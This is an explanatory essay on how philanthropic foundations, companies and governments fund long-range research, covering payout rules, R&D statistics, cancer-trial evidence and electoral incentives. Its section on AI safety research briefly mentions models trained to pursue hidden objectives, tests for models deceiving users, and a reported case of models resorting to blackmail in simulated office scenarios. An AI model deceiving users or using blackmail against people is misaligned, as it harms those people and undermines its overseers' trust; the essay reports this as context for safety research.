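# Philanthropic foundations as funders of long-range research and work on public risks

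## What foundations are and who pays for research

A philanthropic foundation is an organisation that holds private wealth and gives part of it away for public purposes such as schooling, medicine or scientific research. The modern American kind dates from the early twentieth century, when Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller used their industrial fortunes to set up permanent institutions with boards and paid staff. Foundations have since paid for laboratories, university departments, drug trials and policy studies. More recently, some of the largest new donors have paid for research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

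Researchers can also seek outside money from companies and governments, which are far richer than foundations. Because foundations cannot spend as much, the case for them rests on what they choose to fund. In one version of that case, the "discovery argument", the political philosopher Rob Reich argues that foundations justify their place in a democracy when they fund long-range policy experiments that firms and elected officials avoid.

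### How an endowed foundation works

A donor sets up a foundation by giving money, or more often company shares, to a new legal entity. The donor cannot take the gift back, but donors and their relatives often sit on the board that controls it. The board sets the purposes, hires the staff and approves the larger grants. Investment managers look after the assets, known as the endowment, and the returns pay for the grants. An endowed foundation has no customers or voters and does not need to raise money.

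Endowments vary widely in size. The 115 institutions in Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Flash Statistics Report* (2026) held $255 billion in long-term investments at the end of 2025. Their mean endowment was $2.2 billion but the median was $422 million, so a few very large foundations hold much of the money. These institutions have substantial investment portfolios, and most American foundations are much smaller.

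In the United States, a donor can deduct cash gifts to a private foundation from taxable income, up to 30% of that income in a year, and gifts of appreciated shares up to 20%. Neither the donor nor the foundation pays ordinary capital gains tax on the shares. The foundation pays a tax on its investment income, set at 1.39% since 2020. In exchange for these tax advantages, it must publish a yearly return that lists its grants, avoid business dealings with its insiders, and stay out of lobbying. Together, the foundation and its insiders can usually own no more than 20% of any one company.

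The best-known obligation is the payout rule. Congress introduced a minimum payout in 1969, amid open hostility to foundations, and settled on the present formula in 1981. A private foundation that mainly makes grants must distribute about 5% of the average value of its investment assets each year, and it has until the end of the following year to do so. A foundation with $1 billion invested must distribute roughly $50 million. Grants, reasonable administrative costs, and certain loans or investments with a charitable purpose count towards the total, but fees to investment managers do not. The foundation pays a penalty tax on any shortfall. Canada also requires charities to spend a minimum percentage of their investment assets, while British law sets no such figure.

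Five per cent is the minimum, and foundations as a group seem to spend more. *Foundation Giving Projected to Hit Record $122 Billion in 2026* (Cummings, 2026) reports estimates from FoundationMark, a firm that tracks foundations' investments, that endowments total about $1.75 trillion and payouts are between 6.8% and 7.2% of assets. These payout figures are averages, so many foundations may still stay close to the minimum. A foundation whose investments earn more than its payout plus inflation can keep giving indefinitely, which is why so many have no closing date.

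### Other vehicles for giving

Foundations take more than one legal form, and much private giving does not pass through a foundation. This matters especially for AI, because much of the money from AI fortunes moves through newer giving vehicles.

A public charity gets its support from many sources, commonly public donations, government grants or fees. Universities, museums and most think tanks are public charities. Donors get more generous deductions for gifts to public charities than for gifts to private foundations. Public charities are also exempt from the 5% rule and may do some lobbying. A community foundation, which pools gifts from many donors in one area, is usually a public charity despite its name. Cambridge Associates' 115 institutions consist of 15 community foundations, 95 private foundations that mainly make grants and five that mainly run their own programmes.

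A donor-advised fund is an account inside a public charity, known as the sponsor. The donor puts in cash or shares, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends grants from the account. The sponsor legally owns the money and has the final say, but it nearly always follows the recommendation. Federal law sets no minimum payout for an individual account, and the sponsor need not disclose which account paid for which grant. These funds also attract founders of young companies because donors can deduct unlisted shares at their current market value. Donors who give the same shares to a private foundation can generally deduct only what the shares originally cost, which for a founder may be almost nothing.

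Grantmaking advisers, by contrast, find and assess projects for other people to fund. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, works largely in this way. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation and related funds. Other advisers are less closely involved. The Science Philanthropy Alliance, which encourages donors to support basic science, says in its annual report, *Navigating a New Era for Discovery*, that it advised nearly 70 funders in 2025 and influenced over $515 million in new funding. "Influenced" is a loose term, and the total no doubt includes some money that donors would have given anyway.

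Finally, a donor can set up a company. The standard example of a philanthropic limited liability company (LLC) is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded in 2015. An LLC can make grants, invest in start-ups, lobby and support political campaigns. It has no payout rule and does not have to publish its grants. However, the donor gets no tax deduction for putting money into the company, only for what it later passes on to charities. The donor can also take the money back, so a pledge to an LLC is a weaker commitment than a gift to a foundation.

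A single grant may involve several of these bodies. For example, an adviser may recommend a project, a donor may agree to fund it, and a sponsor may send the money, with only the sponsor's name appearing in the public record. Totals for "foundation giving" therefore miss some of the private money behind research, and the missing part is probably larger in AI than in older fields.

### Who pays for research

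The most complete figures on American research funding come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation. Its *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) divides research and development (R&D) into three types by purpose. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular use in mind. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes.

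The United States carried out an estimated $993 billion of R&D in 2024, including $145 billion of basic research, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) found that business paid for 75% of the total, or $743 billion, and the federal government for 19%. Two-thirds of the spending was for experimental development. Virtually all of the business money stayed within the business sector, so very little of it reached university scientists.

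The figures below use 2023 estimates from NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector* and *U.S. basic research expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*, which show nonprofits separately. NCSES later lowered the 2023 total for all R&D to $937 billion, which barely affects the shares.

| Source of funds, 2023 | All R&D ($bn) | Share | Basic research ($bn) | Share |
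|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 709.2 | 75% | 48.2 | 35% |
| Federal government | 172.3 | 18% | 56.0 | 41% |
| Universities' own funds | 29.0 | 3% | 18.4 | 13% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 22.6 | 2% | 12.1 | 9% |
| State and local government | 6.4 | 1% | 3.5 | 2% |
| Total | 939.6 | | 138.2 | |

The federal government is the largest funder of basic research, though not of R&D as a whole, and nonprofits' share of basic research funding is nearly four times their share of all R&D funding. The federal lead has shrunk since 2000, when the federal government paid for 58% of basic research and business for 19%. Nonprofits paid for 9% in 2000 and pay for the same share now. These figures should be read with some caution because NCSES has changed its methods since 2000, and it models the split between basic and other research for every funder except the federal government.

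"Nonprofit" is also a much wider category than "foundation", and includes research institutes that spend their own income on their own laboratories. NCSES's *U.S. Nonprofits Spent $31 Billion on R&D Activities in FY 2023* reports that nonprofits other than universities paid for $8.4 billion of their research from internal funds, while foundations and all other outside nonprofits contributed $2.7 billion. Universities received another $6.7 billion from nonprofits in the same year, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*. Together, the $2.7 billion and $6.7 billion come to about $9.4 billion, or 1% of American R&D. This rough total includes money from disease charities and other bodies that are not foundations, but it may miss gifts that universities record under other headings.

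The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) gives a much larger figure. It estimates that philanthropy supported $27.0 billion of research at universities and nonprofit institutes in 2024, or 21% of the total there, while the federal government supported $63.3 billion, or half. The two figures for philanthropy are compatible because the Alliance leaves out companies and government laboratories, counts applied research as well as basic, and defines philanthropy more broadly. Its definition includes the support that universities draw from endowments left by past donors, as the *Research Policy Forum on Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026) notes. That report comes from the Universities Research Association (URA), a consortium of research universities. Endowment support is philanthropic, but no foundation today decides where that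 money goes, so the 21% is a poor guide to what current foundations could redirect.

Research is only one of the things foundations support. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates that foundations gave $117.15 billion for all purposes in 2025, out of $617.2 billion in total American charitable giving. (FoundationMark's estimate is lower, at about $112 billion.) Donors gave foundations $79.05 billion that year, so new money keeps flowing into endowments as foundations make grants.

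If American foundations spent their whole $117 billion on research, instead of also funding schools, clinics and orchestras, the total would be less than a sixth of what business spends on R&D and about three-fifths of what the federal government spends. It would equal four-fifths of the country's spending on basic research. Foundations could never replace business or government in every field, but they can easily be the main funder in a small or neglected one, where a few million dollars a year is a lot.

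### Public goods, externalities and additionality

Whether a small funder matters depends on what larger ones leave unfunded. Economists describe such gaps using the concept of a public good, which is something that many people can use at once and from which it is hard to exclude those who have not paid. The discovery that smoking causes lung cancer is an example. One person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and once the result was published, its discoverers had no practical way to charge the people who quit smoking because of it.

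An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that produced it. The National Science Board describes one that is common in research, the knowledge "spillover," in which one inventor's ideas lead other inventors to further ideas. The first inventor's employer paid for the work, but some of the gain goes to rivals and strangers. An employer that considers only its own gains will ignore these benefits to others when it decides how much research to fund.

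Additionality is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation gives a laboratory $1 million to study antibiotic resistance. If a federal agency would otherwise have paid for the same study, the grant's effect is whatever the agency does with the $1 million it saves, which may be better or worse than the study. If nobody else would have paid for another ten years, the grant makes the study happen a decade sooner. The grant is the same size in both cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so claims about a foundation's impact nearly always depend on a judgement about what other funders would have done.

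### Four meanings of "time horizon"

Admirers of foundations often call them long-term funders. The term can have at least four meanings, which are easy to confuse.

A time horizon is how far ahead a decision-maker counts results when choosing what to fund. A funder that gives weight to a vaccine thirty years away has a long time horizon. People also use the term for how long the decision-maker will stay in charge. A minister who expects to move on in two years may care about the distant future but have little chance to see a project through.

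Judging results early is a problem for basic research, whose effects may not appear for many years, as the National Science Board points out. A reviewer who wants to see success after eighteen months will tend to favour work that was nearly finished at the start. The length of guaranteed funding matters too, because it determines whether a laboratory can hire, train and keep people.

These can differ within one institution. For example, a foundation with a permanent endowment might work to prevent pandemics, and its board might value lives saved in 2080 as much as lives saved next year. But its president would probably leave within six years and want to achieve something before then. Its programme staff might ask for published results after two years. If its grants ran for only one year at a time, a virologist it supports could not offer a new colleague a three-year contract.

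## Why companies leave long-range research unfunded

A company may turn down promising research because the benefit would come too late, or because most of the benefit would go to other people. Only the first reason has to do with time, though critics of business often blame both on "short-termism". *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives an example of each. A vaccine that men took at 20 to prevent prostate cancer would be very valuable, but the trial would take decades because the disease mostly strikes from their fifties onwards. No company would pay for a trial of whether a certain exercise routine prevents heart disease, because the result would be a public good.

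### Delay and leakage

Economists account for delay with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a decision-maker marks down a future benefit when comparing it with one today. They use the term appropriability for the share of a discovery's value that its funder can keep. The rest goes to others as spillovers.

Suppose a discovery will be worth $100 million to the world in 30 years. Society might discount that value at 3% a year and a company at 10%. The table shows what the discovery is worth today at each rate, both to a funder that keeps all the value and to one that keeps a fifth.

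| Discount rate | Keeps all the value | Keeps a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $41.2 million | $8.2 million |
| 10% | $5.7 million | $1.1 million |

The discovery is worth $41.2 million to society today but only $1.1 million to the company, about one thirty-sixth as much. The company's higher discount rate divides the value by about seven, and leakage to others divides it by five. If the research cost $2 million, the company would not fund it, but it would if it could keep all the value or if it used society's discount rate. If the research cost $10 million, neither change alone would be enough.

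Which of the two matters more depends on how long the benefit takes to arrive. Leakage divides the value by five however long the wait, while the gap between 3% and 10% compounds. Over ten years the higher rate only roughly halves the value. It takes about 25 years to reduce the value as much as leakage does, and over 50 years it divides the value by 27. On these assumptions, leakage is the bigger obstacle for research expected to pay off within two decades.

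A fifth is also a generous assumption, since Budish and colleagues cite estimates that drug companies keep between 2% and 20% of the social value of their innovations. At 2%, the company in the example would count about $115,000. Impatience explains only part of the gap between the 3% and 10% rates. Investors also demand a higher return for bearing risk, and research is risky. A funder that can spread its money over many projects may reasonably require a lower return.

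### Nelson and Arrow on basic research

The classic account of leakage comes from two economists who worked with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. One of them, Richard Nelson, argued in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) that the profit motive leads companies to do about the right amount of research when they can predict the result and capture its full value. Some applied research comes close to meeting these conditions, but basic research does not, because its results are hard to predict and are often most valuable as material for other research.

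Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who was studying chicken cholera when he happened to inoculate some birds with a weak culture. They fell ill, recovered, and then survived a fresh dose that should have killed them. A poultry company that had paid for the work might have sold healthier chickens, but it would have had no claim on the human vaccines that followed. Nelson thought companies with many product lines were the most likely to support basic research, since one of those lines might have a use for an unexpected finding. He also mentioned the delay before research brings returns as a separate obstacle for companies that put survival and near-term profit first.

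Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons for underinvestment, none of which was delay. The first was risk. An insurer that covered a laboratory against failure would weaken the laboratory's incentive to succeed, so companies have to bear most of the risk themselves. A large corporation can partly insure itself by running many small projects.

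His second reason was that knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Patents only partly solve this problem. A company that discovers that a metal resists high heat might charge those who use the metal for that purpose, but it would struggle to charge an inventor who tested related metals because of the discovery, or that inventor's customers.

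The third reason, "increasing returns in use", is that knowledge costs almost nothing to share once it exists. The ideal price is therefore close to zero, but at that price the inventor earns nothing. Any price high enough to reward the research will also put off some people who could have used it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose output is useful only for making further discoveries.

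Arrow concluded that the money for research would have to come from government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria". His paper ends by suggesting that research institutes funded by industry, government and private philanthropy could play a larger part. He thought that, without profits as a guide, such funders would find it hard to decide how much to spend and to make sure that researchers spent it well.

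Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of his early argument but corrected parts of it. He had assumed that nobody could patent basic science, but companies and universities have since patented isolated genes and antibodies used mainly in research. Such patents let owners keep more of the value, but also let them shut out other researchers, which Nelson believed slowed progress. He also came to see that much basic research starts from a practical problem.

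Nelson also objected to the habit of explaining universities and public laboratories simply as a response to "market failure", because showing that one institution does a job badly does not explain why another exists. Similarly, companies may neglect basic research, but that does not show that foundations would choose it well.

Companies do fund some long-range research. Business pays for about a third of American basic research, according to NCSES figures. Some of that work leads to products, and some helps a company follow its field. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm needs research of its own to recognise and use what others discover.

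### Evidence from cancer trials

Nobody can observe the research that companies would have done if it had paid off sooner. Budish and colleagues addressed this problem by studying cancer drugs. To win approval for a cancer drug, a company must usually show that patients who take it live longer. Trials therefore take longer when patients are expected to live longer, so survival time is a rough measure of how long a company must wait for its research to pay off.

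Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 differed in how long they took and who paid for them. A biotechnology company paid for the first, which enrolled men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The US National Cancer Institute paid for the second, which enrolled men with early-stage cancer, followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in all.

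The researchers matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records, and sorted the patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survive for five years. About 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancers, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Groups with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average, and the pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients.

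Early cancers might have fewer trials because their treatments are harder to improve, not because the trials take longer. To test this, the researchers looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators accept a "surrogate endpoint", an early sign such as a blood cell count that stands in for survival. Trials of these blood cancers can be short even when patients live for many years. If delay were the problem, good survival prospects should not reduce the number of blood cancer trials, and they did not. Blood cancers also had more than twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate.

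Among patients with very poor prospects, for whom surrogate endpoints save little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This rules out the possibility that blood cancers are easier to treat in general for some other reason, though they could still be easier to treat in the patients who live longest.

Even a funder acting purely in the public interest would prefer quick results, so the study also compared publicly and privately funded trials. For each ten-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 8.6% and the number of privately funded ones by about 13%. Nearly all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded. The registry lists no sponsor for about half of all trials, which weakens this comparison, but the history of prevention drugs fits it. All six that US regulators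 had approved relied on either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial.

The researchers then estimated the loss of life. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, and the gap was widest where patients' prospects were already good. If the other cancers had followed the same pattern as blood cancers, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about 1.07 more years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, that comes to about 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per life-year.

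The estimate's margin of error runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. The estimate also includes all the gains that shorter trials would have brought, even those from research that any funder would have started sooner, so the loss from companies' distorted incentives is an unknown part of the total.

### How patents turn delay into leakage

Patents give even patient companies a reason to avoid long trials, although companies in the cancer study may have avoided them out of impatience. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies file before trials begin because a rival might otherwise file first. Each year of testing then uses up a year of protection. Once the patent expires, competitors can copy the drug, and the company loses most of the drug's value.

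Budish and colleagues set this out in a simple model. A company develops a drug if its yearly profit, multiplied by the number of years it can expect to sell under patent, covers the cost. Society gains if the drug's yearly social value, multiplied by its whole useful life, covers the cost. Both counts of years give less weight to later ones. If a company is no more impatient than society, the share of a drug's useful life that falls under patent is

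1 − δ^(20 − t)

where t is the length of the trials in years and δ is the value of next year's benefit relative to this year's, allowing for the chance that a better drug comes along. Take δ as 0.95. With three years of trials, the company has a monopoly for 58% of the drug's discounted useful life. With 18 years, it has one for 10%.

American law makes up for some of this. Since 1984 a qualifying drug has had its patent extended by half a year for each year in trials, up to five years in total, and since 2010 some biological drugs have had 12 years of protection from the date of approval. The model supports going further and giving the longest protection after approval to the drugs that take longest to test. That would not reduce companies' impatience, and the cancer data cannot show how much of the problem is due to impatience and how much to patents. Earlier studies also found little sign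 that strengthening patents leads to more research.

Companies would have less reason to avoid long-range research if better surrogate endpoints shortened the wait for results. The US government paid for the Framingham Heart Study, which over several decades identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Regulators came to accept both as surrogate endpoints, and most statins and similar heart drugs reached the market on that basis. No single drug company had much reason to fund the study, because its rivals would have gained as much from it. Once the government had funded it, the wait for results from many other research projects was shorter, and companies paid for those projects themselves.

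### The dispute over corporate short-termism

It is harder to settle whether companies are too impatient. The economist Jeremy Stein argued in 1989 that managers may give up good investments to raise this year's profits, because investors, who cannot see inside the company, judge it by those profits. Even if investors know this happens, a manager who stopped would look worse than the rest.

Some later evidence is consistent with the idea that stock markets make companies focus on the short term. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found that American companies listed on the stock market invested less than similar unlisted ones and responded less to new opportunities. Shai Bernstein found that the quality of companies' own research fell after they went public. But Budish and colleagues point out that Bernstein did not directly measure how long the research took to reach the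 market, so lower quality may not mean a shorter horizon.

The opposing argument is that investors do value distant profits, because a share is a claim on all of a company's future profits. If those profits grow by 5% a year and investors discount them at 10%, profits more than ten years away account for about 63% of the share price. Investors have also backed companies whose profits were years away. Amazon joined the stock market in 1997 and did not report a full-year profit until 2003. Moderna was worth about $7.5 billion when it listed in 2018, with no product on sale. These are famous successes and do not show that investors price distant profits correctly on average, but they are evidence against the idea that investors look no further than the next quarter.

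Budish and colleagues judged in 2015 that there was little evidence for or against short-termism, partly because the theory concerns decisions that investors cannot see. Even if investors are willing to back long-term projects, some of the benefits of a company's research still go to others. Amazon's and Moderna's shareholders waited for profits that they expected the companies to keep. However patient they were, they would not have paid for a discovery that anyone could use.

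### Which AI safety research pays for itself

Leakage of benefits to others probably matters more than delay in AI safety research, the technical and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some of these harms could arrive within a few years, and a benefit five years away is worth only 1.4 times as much at a 3% discount rate as at 10%. The research an AI company will pay for therefore depends mainly on how much of the benefit it can keep.

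A company keeps much of the benefit of safety research when safety makes its product better. Customers want a system that follows instructions and does not invent facts or delete their files, so research on reliability is also product development. A company also gains by avoiding scandals and lawsuits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. In the model, competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The developer can invest too little, because others receive part of the gain from a safer model without fully paying the developer for it.

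Companies have less incentive to prevent harm when the victims are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, which harm people who never agreed to anything. Courts can make companies pay for some of the harm they cause, and families have sued Character.AI, claiming that its chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. But a victim has to trace the harm to its source, so companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly over many people or that appear years later.

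Companies tend to underfund research that also helps their rivals, a problem that Arrow described. If one company pays to develop a new way to test whether a model is deceiving its users, every other company can read the paper. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument about exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and large spillovers. Public grants are the usual remedy. The paper also proposes compulsory insurance through a mutual owned by the AI companies, which would in effect make them share the cost of research that benefits them all.

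Companies do publish some of this work, because it attracts researchers and because an accident at one company could lead to regulation of all of them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) reviewed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published and considered what each company stood to gain. It identified three gaps: risks from AI systems interacting with one another, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result. The last gap has since narrowed. In March 2025, for instance, Anthropic researchers described training a model to pursue a hidden objective and then testing whether other teams could find it.

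A company has least to gain from research that might give it reason to withhold a product. If a study suggests that a new AI model is too dangerous to release, the company loses sales while its competitors carry on, and the public gets most of the benefit. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues more broadly that companies may avoid studying or publicising anything that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Companies do sometimes publish unflattering results. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its own models, like those of its rivals, sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated office scenarios. But companies choose which results to release, and they can have good reasons to hold some back, such as keeping security methods from attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from published papers how often a company has suppressed an unwelcome finding or decided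 not to look for one.

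## Why elected governments neglect distant risks, and when they do not

A government can pay for research that no company would fund, because it raises money through taxes and does not need to sell the results. It loses little when other people benefit from the research, since many of them are its own citizens. Delayed benefits are a bigger problem for it, because politicians have to win elections every few years, and much of what they could do about distant risks would bring benefits only after they had left office.

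### How elections shorten the horizon

Suppose a governor wants to spend $200 million on a levee. Taxpayers notice the cost this year, but the levee may do nothing visible for 20 years. Even when a flood comes, people whose homes stay dry cannot see the damage they escaped. Without a levee, whoever is governor at the time can send helicopters and cheques, and the households that receive them know whom to thank. A governor who cares only about re-election will prefer the rescue, and even one who cares about the public has to beat an opponent who promises lower taxes.

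The economist William Nordhaus gave an early formal version of this argument in "The Political Business Cycle" (1975). In his model, voters judge a government mostly by recent conditions. Stimulating the economy lowers unemployment quickly, but the inflation it causes builds up later. A government that wants another term will therefore accept high unemployment just after an election, to bring inflation down, and stimulate the economy before the next one.

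Nordhaus looked for this cycle in nine countries between 1947 and 1972. He found a strong cycle in the United States, West Germany and New Zealand, but little sign of one in Australia, Britain, Canada or Japan. Economists who later examined budgets and monetary policy in the United States doubted that it explained much even there. The model also works only if voters never learn that a slump follows the boom.

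### What voters rewarded after disasters

Disaster spending allows a more direct test, because researchers can separate what governments spend before a disaster from what they spend afterwards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage. They counted crop compensation and debris removal as relief, and flood control and emergency planning as preparedness. They then tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more of either in the three years before the vote, after accounting for each county's usual voting habits and for national swings.

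Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The federal government also spent much more on relief than on preparedness, as the amounts per person show (in 2008 dollars).

| Three years before the election of | Relief | Preparedness |
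|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The last preparedness figure excludes grants to fire departments, most of which Congress intended to address terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Including these grants raises the figure to $3.55.

Healy and Malhotra compared each county's damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in spending was associated with about 0.1% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion in the three years before each of the last three elections, while preparedness spending averaged about $670 million over the two cycles before. Each dollar spent on preparedness therefore saved about $7 within one cycle and about $15 over its useful life, assuming 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation.

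The well-known $15 figure is imprecise. The statistical margin of error alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average, and the next project would probably save less if governments had already built the most urgent ones. Even at $3, the spending would have been well worth the money.

The study gives less support to Nordhaus's view of voters. Relief in the final year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, so voters did not seem to forget the earlier spending. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes. Hardly any preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters object to prevention itself or just prefer direct payments to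 public goods.

### Whether voters dislike prevention or never hear of it

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention, and more respondents still favored prevention than relief after considering arguments for relief. State and local ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other ballot measures.

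Both studies could be right. Gilens and colleagues asked people what they wanted and told them what a hypothetical governor had spent, but real voters seldom learn that their county has widened its storm drains. Politicians may also misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes 2022 research that found state legislators underestimate public support for preparedness.

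Healy and Malhotra found no sign that large projects win more votes than small ones, as they should if visibility is the problem. They did find a hint that visibility matters. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and civic leaders in planning. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. The agency chose the communities, so other differences between the counties could explain the result.

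Voters pay more attention to prevention for a while after a disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, and the measure won approval even in places that the levees would not protect. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The two polls worded the question differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

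### When governments invest anyway

Some governments do impose costs now for benefits decades later. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, identifies three obstacles to doing so. The first is electoral, since voters have little attention for policy and may notice only the cost. The second is prediction, since officials may not trust forecasts of what a complicated policy will do in 30 years. The third is institutional capacity, since organised groups often prefer shifting the cost onto others to accepting a sacrifice for a later benefit, and a government needs enough authority to stop them.

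Jacobs tests these ideas on pensions in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. In 1983 the main American pension fund was months away from being unable to pay full benefits. Congress brought forward tax rises and agreed to raise the retirement age from 65 to 67, starting in 2000. In the late 1990s Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9%, and to invest the surplus through a board independent of ministers. In both the United States and Canada, politicians from different parties or levels of government shared the blame, and official forecasts showed what waiting would cost.

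Pensions are an easier case than pandemics or basic research, because people know they will grow old and expect a payment when they do. Yet governments also fund long-range research on a large scale, including much of America's basic research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors. Construction began in 1994, and the first detection came in 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. Since 2023 the British government has funded research on AI risks through what is now the AI Security Institute.

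These examples show that elected governments can support work whose results are far off, but their reasons for doing so may be immediate. Research grants pay salaries this year at universities in every state, and a member of Congress can visit the laboratory. DARPA also serves a military that wants new weapons whoever is in office. Research with no local employer and no powerful customer has less political support for public funding, however large its eventual benefits.

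### Devices that lengthen the public horizon

Governments can also protect long-range work by taking some decisions away from politicians who face the next election. Nordhaus suggested this for economic policy, with independent central banks as one model. Congress did something similar for science in 1950, when it gave NSF's director a six-year term and created a National Science Board whose members serve staggered six-year terms. Such rules depend on politicians still respecting them. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that Senate appropriators have expressed alarm at the dismissal of the entire National Science Board.

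Governments can also promise money for several years at once. Congress normally sets agency budgets one year at a time, so a laboratory with a five-year plan faces five chances of a cut. In 2004, however, it set aside $5.6 billion for the next ten years for Project BioShield, a programme to buy medicines and vaccines against biological and other attacks. Companies needed to know that a buyer would still exist when they finished development. Congress later moved some of the money to other purposes.

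Treaties are harder to undo than national spending decisions. CERN, the European physics laboratory, operates under a 1953 convention that requires member states to contribute according to their national income. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. The United States had been building a larger collider in Texas without such a treaty, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. The treaty may not be the only reason for the different outcomes, since the American machine had also gone far over budget. But a European minister who wanted to stop paying would have had to break an agreement with a dozen or more other countries.

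Borrowing moves the cost into the future along with the benefit. In November 2026 California voters approved an $8.4 billion bond for immunology research, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). The vote is good evidence that the public likes medical research, but weaker evidence that it is willing to pay now for later benefits, because later taxpayers will repay most of the debt.

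### Why peer review can favour safe projects

Peer review, in which other scientists judge proposals, keeps politicians out of individual grant decisions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, puts applications through two rounds of review. Most of the resulting awards last five years, and regulations bar the agency from ending them early without cause. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint* (2026) sets out these terms in a lawsuit filed on behalf of researchers over cancelled grants.

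Even when scientists are protected from politicians, other scientists may reject their unusual ideas. NIH reviewers score applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and the agency averages the scores. Suppose five reviewers each give a solid, predictable project a 3, while a bolder project gets a 1 from three of them and a 7 from the other two. The solid project averages 3.0 and the bold one 3.4, so if money is tight the agency funds the solid one, even though most reviewers gave the bold one the best possible score. Reviewers also like to see preliminary results, which a new idea usually lacks.

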